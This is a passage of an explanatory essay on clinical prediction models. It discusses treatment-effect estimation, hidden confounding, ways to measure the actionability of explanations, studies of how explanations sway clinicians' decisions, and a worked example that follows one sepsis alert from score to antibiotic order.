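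A treatment's harms can change whether it is worth giving, even when it clearly works. In the example with 2,000 patients, treating 100 severe cases prevents 20 deaths and treating 100 mild cases prevents 5. If the drug also causes permanent kidney failure in 4% of patients, that adds 4 kidney failures in each group. The benefit still clearly outweighs the harm in severe cases, but a patient with a mild case might reasonably refuse.

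### Models that estimate treatment effects

A treatment-effect model tries to predict how much a particular kind of patient would benefit. It estimates

*τ*(*x*) = *E*[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X* = *x*]

where *Y*(1) is the outcome with treatment, *Y*(0) is the outcome without it and *x* is the patient's characteristics before treatment. The simplest approach is to train one model on treated patients and another on untreated patients, give both the same new patient and subtract. In the example, this gives −20 percentage points for a severe case and −5 for a mild one. The simpler version of König and colleagues' method estimates something very similar, the average result of an action among people who share the characteristics that the action doesn't affect.

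Another approach weights each patient by the inverse of their probability of receiving the treatment they got. Doctors treated 80% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones, so a treated severe patient counts as 1.25 patients and a treated mild one as 10. The 240 deaths among treated severe patients and 5 among treated mild ones then become 300 + 50 = 350 among 2,000 patients, or 17.5%, the same answer as before. Overlap matters here because if doctors had treated only 1 mild patient in 1,000, that patient would stand for all 1,000.

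Choosing whom to treat by estimated benefit can give different results from choosing by estimated risk. A patient with a 90% risk of death may not benefit from any drug, while treatment might lower another patient's risk from 30% to 10%. An alert that ranks patients by risk would put the first patient above the second, even though only the second would benefit from treatment.

Models that predict how much a patient will benefit from a treatment are much harder to check than risk models. A developer can compare a predicted risk of death with what happened, but each patient either received the treatment or didn't, so nobody observes the individual benefit. König and colleagues had to simulate their data because only in a simulation could they see what would have happened to the same person under a different action. With real patients, the best available check is a randomized trial that compares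 treated and untreated patients within groups with a similar predicted benefit.

The main objection is that, without randomization, the estimates rest on an assumption that the data can't test. To see how serious this is, suppose instead that the drug in the example does nothing for severe patients. Some of these patients are frail, which the records don't show. Of the frail patients, 70% die, compared with 20% of the others, and doctors tend not to give frail patients the drug.

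| Severe patients | Frail | Not frail | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 treated | 160, of whom 112 die | 640, of whom 128 die | 240 (30%) |
| 200 untreated | 120, of whom 84 die | 80, of whom 16 die | 100 (50%) |

The totals are the same as in the original example, where the drug prevented 20 deaths per 100 severe patients. A treatment-effect model will therefore estimate the same benefit in both versions, and using more data or a better algorithm won't distinguish them without some information about frailty.

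Researchers can still work out how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away the benefit. Here, frailty would have to affect 60% of untreated patients but only 20% of treated ones, and multiply the risk of death by 3.5. Doctors who know how their colleagues prescribe can judge whether that is believable. If a much weaker confounder would be enough, nobody should act on the estimate. König and colleagues argue that guiding action requires some causal knowledge. That seems right, but doctors already have a good deal of it from trials and physiology, and an estimate from hospital records is worth following only if it is better than what they already know.

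Randomizing treatment removes the hidden confounder because random assignment doesn't depend on frailty. But Caruana and colleagues point out that altering or randomizing patients' care just to collect better data is usually unethical. No ethics committee would let researchers send asthma patients with pneumonia home at random, for example. A trial can be ethical where doctors are truly uncertain, but estimating who benefits takes far more patients than estimating whether a treatment works on average. A trial needs about 430 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 5%. It needs roughly four times as many to have the same chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in benefit between two subgroups of equal size.

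## From an explanation to a clinical action

Most clinical alerts don't include an estimate of how much a treatment would help, so the clinician has to get from the score to a decision some other way. Actionability is how much an output helps a clinician choose between available actions, and it depends on the situation as well as the output. A warning of probable sepsis is highly actionable for a patient nobody has examined yet, but much less so for one who is already on the right antibiotics.

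Actionability is different from plausibility and trust, although the three are easily confused. An explanation that lists a fever and a lactate of 4 is plausible, but a doctor who has already seen both readings learns nothing about what to do. Trust is a clinician's willingness to rely on an output, and a persuasive display can raise it even when the model is wrong. An output can also be actionable without explaining the disease. If the screen shows that a lactate result is nine times the previous one and may be in the wrong units, the nurse has a reason to repeat the test.

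### Two ways to measure actionability

Ehrmann, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Making machine learning matter to clinicians*, define actionability as a model's ability to improve medical decisions compared with clinicians' judgement alone. They propose measuring it by how much the model reduces uncertainty, expressed as entropy. For a list of possible diagnoses *s* with probabilities *p*(*s*),

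*H* = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*) and Δ = *H*₀ − *H*_m

where *H*₀ is the entropy of the clinicians' own estimates, *H*_m is the entropy of the model's, and Δ is the actionability, averaged over many test patients. The table gives invented estimates for one patient from a clinician and two models.

| Diagnosis | Clinician alone | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 40% | 85% | 5% |
| Dehydration | 30% | 5% | 5% |
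| Heart failure | 20% | 5% | 85% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Entropy | 1.85 bits | 0.85 bits | 0.85 bits |

Both models reduce the entropy by 1 bit, so they get the same actionability score, although at most one can be right about the patient. Ehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score may be confidently wrong. They also note that a useful model can increase uncertainty, for example by correctly raising the probability of disease in a patient doctors thought was safe.

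A second version of the measure covers treatment. It uses the probability of each future state *s*′, averaged over the treatments *a* that the clinician or the model might choose:

*p*(*s*′ | *s*) = Σ_a *p*\*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) π(*a* | *s*)

Here *p*\* is the probability of that future state after a given treatment, and π is the probability of choosing the treatment. Suppose 90% of patients recover with antibiotic A and 60% with antibiotic B. A clinician who is equally likely to choose either gives the patient a 75% chance of recovery, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. A model that always recommends A lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits. But a model that always recommended a drug with a 10% recovery rate would also lower it to 0.47 bits, because entropy measures only how predictable the outcome is.

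Ehrmann and colleagues intend their measure only as an early filter, for developers choosing among hundreds of candidate models. For the final evaluation they recommend net benefit, which weighs true alerts against false ones:

net benefit = (true alerts / *n*) − (false alerts / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The threshold *t* is the lowest risk at which a clinician would act. The invented sepsis alert produces 400 true alerts and 1,425 false ones in 10,000 visits. For a clinician who would act at a 10% risk, its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.1425/9 = 0.024, which is better than having no alert. For one who would act only at 25%, it is 0.040 − 0.1425/3 = −0.008, so following every alert would be worse than ignoring them all. Net benefit counts every true alert as equally helpful, whether the patient is already on antibiotics or has not been noticed by anyone.

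Neither measure assesses the explanation beside the score. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) offers a 14-item checklist for evaluating explanations. Clinicians rate each explanation's relevance to the task, coherence with clinical reasoning, and actionability on separate four-point scales, with actionability ranging from "not actionable" to "highly actionable". Other items cover correctness, stability, bias and causal validity. Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding the three ratings together, since an explanation can make sense and still be of no use. Their example is a long hospital stay, which is associated with a higher risk of getting worse but gives the clinician nothing to act on.

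They recommend that dashboards show only highly relevant, actionable variables, with others as optional context. This would shorten the display, but it could hide what the model relied on. Raters might give an antibiotic order a low actionability score because it isn't something to treat, and the designers might then leave it out. For the man with the open fracture, the antibiotic order was the only line that would have let his doctor dismiss the alert.

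The checklist is provisional, and its developers plan to refine it with a wider panel of experts. None of its items requires measuring clinicians' decisions or patients' outcomes. Every expert could therefore give an explanation the top rating for actionability even if it doesn't change treatment.

### What explanations do to treatment decisions

Experiments in which clinicians choose a treatment give a more direct answer. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while they chose treatments for patients with sepsis, with recommendations from a model. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the model, but the clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. For instance, a doctor might accept the suggested blood-pressure drug but hold back the fluids.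 Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) report in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* that the clinicians found comparisons between alternative treatments particularly persuasive.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe doses of two drugs for a series of patients. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a model's suggestion, or the suggestion with a simple list of important features. The model's suggestion shifted prescriptions significantly, but adding the explanation did not increase its influence. The doctors' opinions of the explanation's usefulness didn't match how much it had influenced them.

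A later experiment did find that explanations increased acceptance. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied 63 doctors who prescribe blood products before surgery. They measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A doctor who first orders two units of blood, sees a recommendation of four and changes the order to three has a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.50 when doctors saw only the model's result, 0.61 when they also saw a SHAP chart, and 0.73 when they saw the result with both a SHAP chart and a written clinical explanation.

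The two results may differ because the tasks and explanations differed, and a written clinical explanation contains much more than a list of features. Both experiments mainly show how far advice moved doctors, not whether it moved them closer to the best treatment. The weight of advice is just as high when a doctor accepts a harmful recommendation as when they accept a good one. If a model is right 80% of the time, an explanation that makes doctors follow all of its advice more closely will improve some decisions and worsen others. An explanation makes doctors better at judging advice only if they follow correct recommendations more and wrong ones no more than before.

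### What clinicians say they would do

Interviews can show how people interpret a display, but they are a weak guide to behaviour, as the doctors' misjudgement of their own reactions suggests. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive-care units. They saw a prototype that warned of deterioration up to eight hours ahead and explained its warnings using two methods, which gave different reasons. In one scenario, one method's main reason matched the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's ordinary alarm, while none of the other method's reasons did.

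The disagreement didn't trouble the participants much. They said an alert would make them go and examine the patient, whichever reasons it listed, and several said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. This is sensible if the action is a bedside visit, which is the same for both explanations. It would be riskier if one explanation suggested a breathing problem and the other blood loss, and the doctor began treatment based on one of them. The prediction was also correct in every scenario, so the interviews don't show how clinicians would react to conflicting reasons for a false alarm.

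Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German professionals, most of them cardiologists, about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Each saw the same patient with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactual explanations, and a rule based on two laboratory values. Twelve ranked the SHAP chart first, mainly because they could read it quickly. But *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024), a study of 11 Dutch clinicians, suggests that the simplicity of scores like SHAP's can also make them hard to believe.

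The counterfactual table drew the most comments about choosing a therapy, and these show how easily readers can mistake a hypothetical for advice. One cardiologist said the table showed which treatments to pursue to lower the patient's risk. Another warned that it might lead someone to give a blood transfusion to raise the haemoglobin, which would have been the wrong treatment. A third participant pointed out that doctors can't directly change NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart and one of the main inputs. Six of the 15 participants at first misread the alternative scenarios as a series of readings over time. The participants therefore disagreed about whether the table was actionable partly because some of them mistook a description of the model for a claim about treatment.

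### Systems that connect a prediction to care

*Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2018) describes Prescience, a system that predicts whether a patient's blood oxygen will fall dangerously low during an operation. The researchers trained it on minute-by-minute records from more than 50,000 operations. Its screen shows the risk and the factors that raise or lower it. When the researchers played recorded cases to anaesthesiologists, they estimated the risk clearly better with the system than without it. From this, the researchers calculated that if anaesthesiologists now anticipate 15% of such episodes, they could anticipate 30% with the system's help.

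The test of Prescience measured only prediction, and nobody changed a patient's care in it, so it doesn't show that the explanations lead to better action, even though many of the episodes involved factors that an anaesthesiologist can change. The anaesthesiologists also saw the risk and its explanation together, so the risk alone might have produced the whole improvement in their predictions. Isolating the explanation's effect would have required a group that saw only the risk.

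TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) is a sepsis alert that five US hospitals used in routine care. When it fired, the doctor could open a page with the readings behind the alert, confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis, and order treatment. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Among patients with sepsis and an alert, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter for those whose alert was confirmed within three hours than for the rest.

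*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no clinician did, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones, not care with and without TREWS. The patients with a slow response may have had less typical symptoms or arrived when the department was overcrowded, and either could raise mortality in ways the adjustment missed. TREWS combined the score with its reasons, a required judgement and a route to treatment orders. The study can't show how much the reasons contributed, because every clinician could see them.

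*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* is the closest attempt to isolate an explanation's effect. Its model recommends an insulin dose for inpatients with type 2 diabetes, and the screen lists the ten most important reasons for that dose. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, first unaided, then with the recommended dose, and then with both the dose and its explanation. The researchers judged the clinicians' doses against those of a panel of three specialists.

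| | No help | Recommended dose | Dose with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Doses close to the panel's | not stated | 81.9% | 84.8% |
| Confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The improvement from no help to the explained dose was statistically significant, but the further gain from adding the explanation was not. Every clinician also went through the conditions in the same order, at least a week apart, so some of the gain at the last stage could come from practice with the same 40 patients. Confidence rose at each stage, but most of the improvement in accuracy came from the less experienced clinicians. The more experienced ones became more confident without choosing noticeably better doses.

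The researchers then tested whether the content of the explanation mattered. In ten further cases, they kept the recommended dose but, without telling the clinicians, shuffled the reasons so that the features no longer matched their effects. The benefit shrank or turned into harm, especially for less experienced clinicians. This is good evidence that the clinicians were reading the explanations, but it is less clear that the false reasons led to worse doses, because the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence. A clinician who sensibly became less confident on seeing nonsensical reasons would also score lower.

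The genuine explanations are also a problem, because changes that made them more plausible may have made them less faithful to the model. Three specialists reviewed early versions, and the engineers added constraints until the reasons agreed with medical knowledge. One explanation originally showed a combination of rising blood sugar and a reduced insulin dose as lowering the recommended dose, and after the change showed it as raising the dose. But the constraints applied only to the explanation, not to the model that calculated the dose. If the model really had responded in the wrong direction, the corrected explanation would hide a fault that a doctor ought to know about.

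### Sepsis models with explanations but no tested action

Most explained models have not reached even this stage. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed 75 studies of models that predict death or other outcomes in adults with sepsis, excluding alerts that only detect its onset. Sixty-four studies included explanations, most often SHAP values, but few connected them to a risk threshold, a treatment decision or clinicians' behaviour. Only three studies included a prospective evaluation.

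The explanations usually ranked the features that mattered most across all patients, which gives a doctor little help with an individual patient. These features typically included age, lactate, kidney function and drugs that raise blood pressure. Mazza and colleagues warn against treating such features as causes and argue that a model should help with a specific choice, such as whether to call a senior doctor, increase monitoring or review the goals of care.

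The evidence for many of the predictions was also weak. Mazza and colleagues rated 45 of the studies as having a high risk of bias and none as clearly low-risk. Only 27 tested the model on outside data, and 69 used versions of the same public intensive-care database from one Boston hospital. An explanation can't make up for this. If a model's ranking of patients doesn't carry over to a new hospital, explaining that ranking clearly gives the doctor there no better reason to act on it.

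### A trial that puts the response first

In *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that research should move from explaining predictions to making them actionable, because lists of SHAP values don't lead to clinical actions. Their South Korean trial, VITAL-MD, tests DeepCARS, which uses four vital signs to score a ward patient's risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. When the score passes a threshold, the hospital's rapid response team reviews the patient. Staff are trained beforehand to interpret the score and respond to alerts.

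Four hospitals switched from their usual warning scores to DeepCARS one after another, in random order, between April 2025 and March 2026. The main outcome is cardiac arrest among patients whose score passes the threshold at least once. The software also calculated scores before the switch but hid them from clinicians, so the researchers can identify comparable patients in both periods. They planned for about 7,000 such patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cardiac arrests from 6.7% to 4.0%. This is a large drop to expect, and the trial could easily miss a drop half that size. Kim and colleagues expect the first results in 2027.

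The trial will give much better evidence on patient outcomes than the studies of Prescience or TREWS. But it doesn't compare guidance with explanations, since no group of clinicians will see DeepCARS with SHAP values. Clinicians also don't have to respond to alerts. If cardiac arrests fall, the cause could be the more accurate score, the training or both. Kim and colleagues plan to study which actions follow an alert and how quickly, but patients who get a quick response may again differ from those who don't. VUNO, which makes DeepCARS, employs some of the researchers, though independent statisticians will analyse the outcomes.

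### Competing ways to get from prediction to care

One proposal is to improve the explanations. Haas and colleagues suggest a layered display, with a quick chart for routine cases and more detail on request. Others would show similar past patients or compare the likely results of different treatments. This approach keeps doctors in control and lets them use knowledge that the model lacks. The insulin study gives it some support, particularly for inexperienced staff, but they were also the most vulnerable to bad explanations. Comparing treatments also goes beyond explaining the model, because it requires evidence of what each treatment does.

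Another proposal ties each alert to a protocol, as at the San Diego hospitals that use COMPOSER, where a nurse had to state whether treatment was under way or a doctor needed to know. Without a clear response, a score may change nothing. Kim and colleagues describe a randomized trial called CoMET, in which a passive display of patients' risk of deterioration did not improve outcomes. In another trial, CONCERN, a warning system based on nurses' records was followed by significantly fewer deaths. The systems and hospitals differed in many ways, so the contrast doesn't prove that the response explains the different results. A protocol can also increase the harm from false alerts. If every alert from the invented system led to antibiotics, 1,425 patients without sepsis would receive them.

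A system could also recommend the treatment itself. This saves the clinician from turning a list of features into an order, and Nagendran and colleagues' experiment suggests that doctors respond to such advice. But that influence makes errors more dangerous, and the recommendation has to rest on evidence about cause and effect, not on a model of risk. Some clinicians would not accept treatment recommendations from a model. One of Rahman's participants would use a model to decide whom to see first, but said, "I do not trust it to tell me what dose of drug to use".

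The last proposal, which is closest to the position of Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, is to validate predictions thoroughly and leave out explanations of individual cases. This avoids the false reassurance they warn about, but doctors would still need another way to tell true alerts from false ones. VITAL-MD tests a similar approach.

These proposals are partly compatible. For a sepsis alert, the most defensible combination at present is probably a validated score and a protocol that sends a clinician to examine the patient but doesn't start treatment. The explanation could be available on request, mainly to help the clinician notice an irrelevant reason for the alert, such as the fracture patient's antibiotic order. A treatment recommendation would have to wait for trial evidence on that treatment. The case for this combination rests more on the small burden of an examination than on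 proof that it saves lives.

### One sepsis alert from score to order

A 72-year-old woman arrives at the hypothetical emergency department with a temperature of 38.6, a heart rate of 112 and a lactate of 3.1. Her score passes the alert threshold. The table shows the steps from the alert to a treatment order.

| Step | Evidence the step needs | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The program reads her results | Checks of units, timing and missing tests | An impossible value or a missing blood count |
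| The model calculates a score | Validation on local patients before treatment begins | A warning that she is unlike the validation patients or that the score is probably wrong |
| The alert calls a doctor | The predictive value at this threshold | An alarm that the model has become less accurate |
| The doctor examines her | Proof that the examination separates true alerts from false ones | A better explanation for her readings |
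| The doctor orders antibiotics | Trials of early antibiotics in similar patients | An allergy, or a likely harm greater than the benefit |

At the department's usual sepsis rate of 5%, 22% of patients with an alert have sepsis. Suppose that immediate antibiotics prevent 4 deaths per 100 patients with sepsis and cause harm equivalent to 2 deaths per 100 patients without it. Treatment then does more good than harm only if the probability of sepsis is above 2 / (2 + 4), or 33%. The probability after an alert is 22%, so an alert alone doesn't justify immediate antibiotics.

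The examination can supply the missing evidence. Suppose doctors find a likely source of infection in 80% of the patients with a true alert and in 20% of those with a false one. Of the 1,825 patients with an alert, 320 with sepsis and 285 without it would then have a likely source, so the probability of sepsis among patients with a likely source is 53%. The woman has pain over one kidney and bacteria in her urine, which point to a likely source, so antibiotics are justified. Among patients without a likely source, the probability is about 7%. These patients don't need antibiotics yet, but 80 of them have sepsis, so the protocol should include a second examination.

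The doctor has to look for evidence the model didn't use. The 22% score already takes the patient's fever, heart rate and lactate into account. If the screen lists these readings as reasons and the doctor treats them as confirmation, the doctor counts the same evidence twice. A plausible explanation makes this mistake more likely. Kidney pain and the urine result are new evidence if they weren't among the model's inputs.

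A failure warning should stop the score from triggering the protocol, but it should not delay the patient's care. If the woman's readings are unlike those in the validation data, the 22% may not apply to her. The screen should then show that the model can't assess her and prompt an examination based on her symptoms. Once the doctor has found a kidney infection with signs of sepsis, they should not delay antibiotics because of a warning about the model.

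A monitoring alarm matters even when nothing is unusual about the patient. If the sepsis rate in the department has fallen from 5% to 2%, only 160 of 1,630 alerts are true. If doctors still found a likely source of infection at the same rates in patients with and without sepsis, they would find one in 128 patients with sepsis and 294 without it. A patient with this finding would then have a 30% probability of sepsis. That is below the 33% needed for treatment, although the score, the explanation and the doctor's findings could be the same as before. The hospital would have to recalculate the predictive value and change the protocol, for example by adding another test before treatment.

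The score can't settle what to order, and its explanation, "lactate +30", doesn't help with the choice either. The right antibiotic depends on the likely bacteria, local resistance, her kidney function and her allergies. Fluids need a separate justification, because a litre that helps one patient with sepsis could push another with a weak heart into respiratory failure.

To learn whether the alert made a difference, the hospital should record whether the doctor already suspected sepsis and when the patient received the first antibiotic. Even good records can't show what would have happened without the alert, so the hospital could also switch it on and off in randomly chosen weeks and compare deaths, treatment times and unnecessary antibiotics among all arriving patients, including those who never trigger it.
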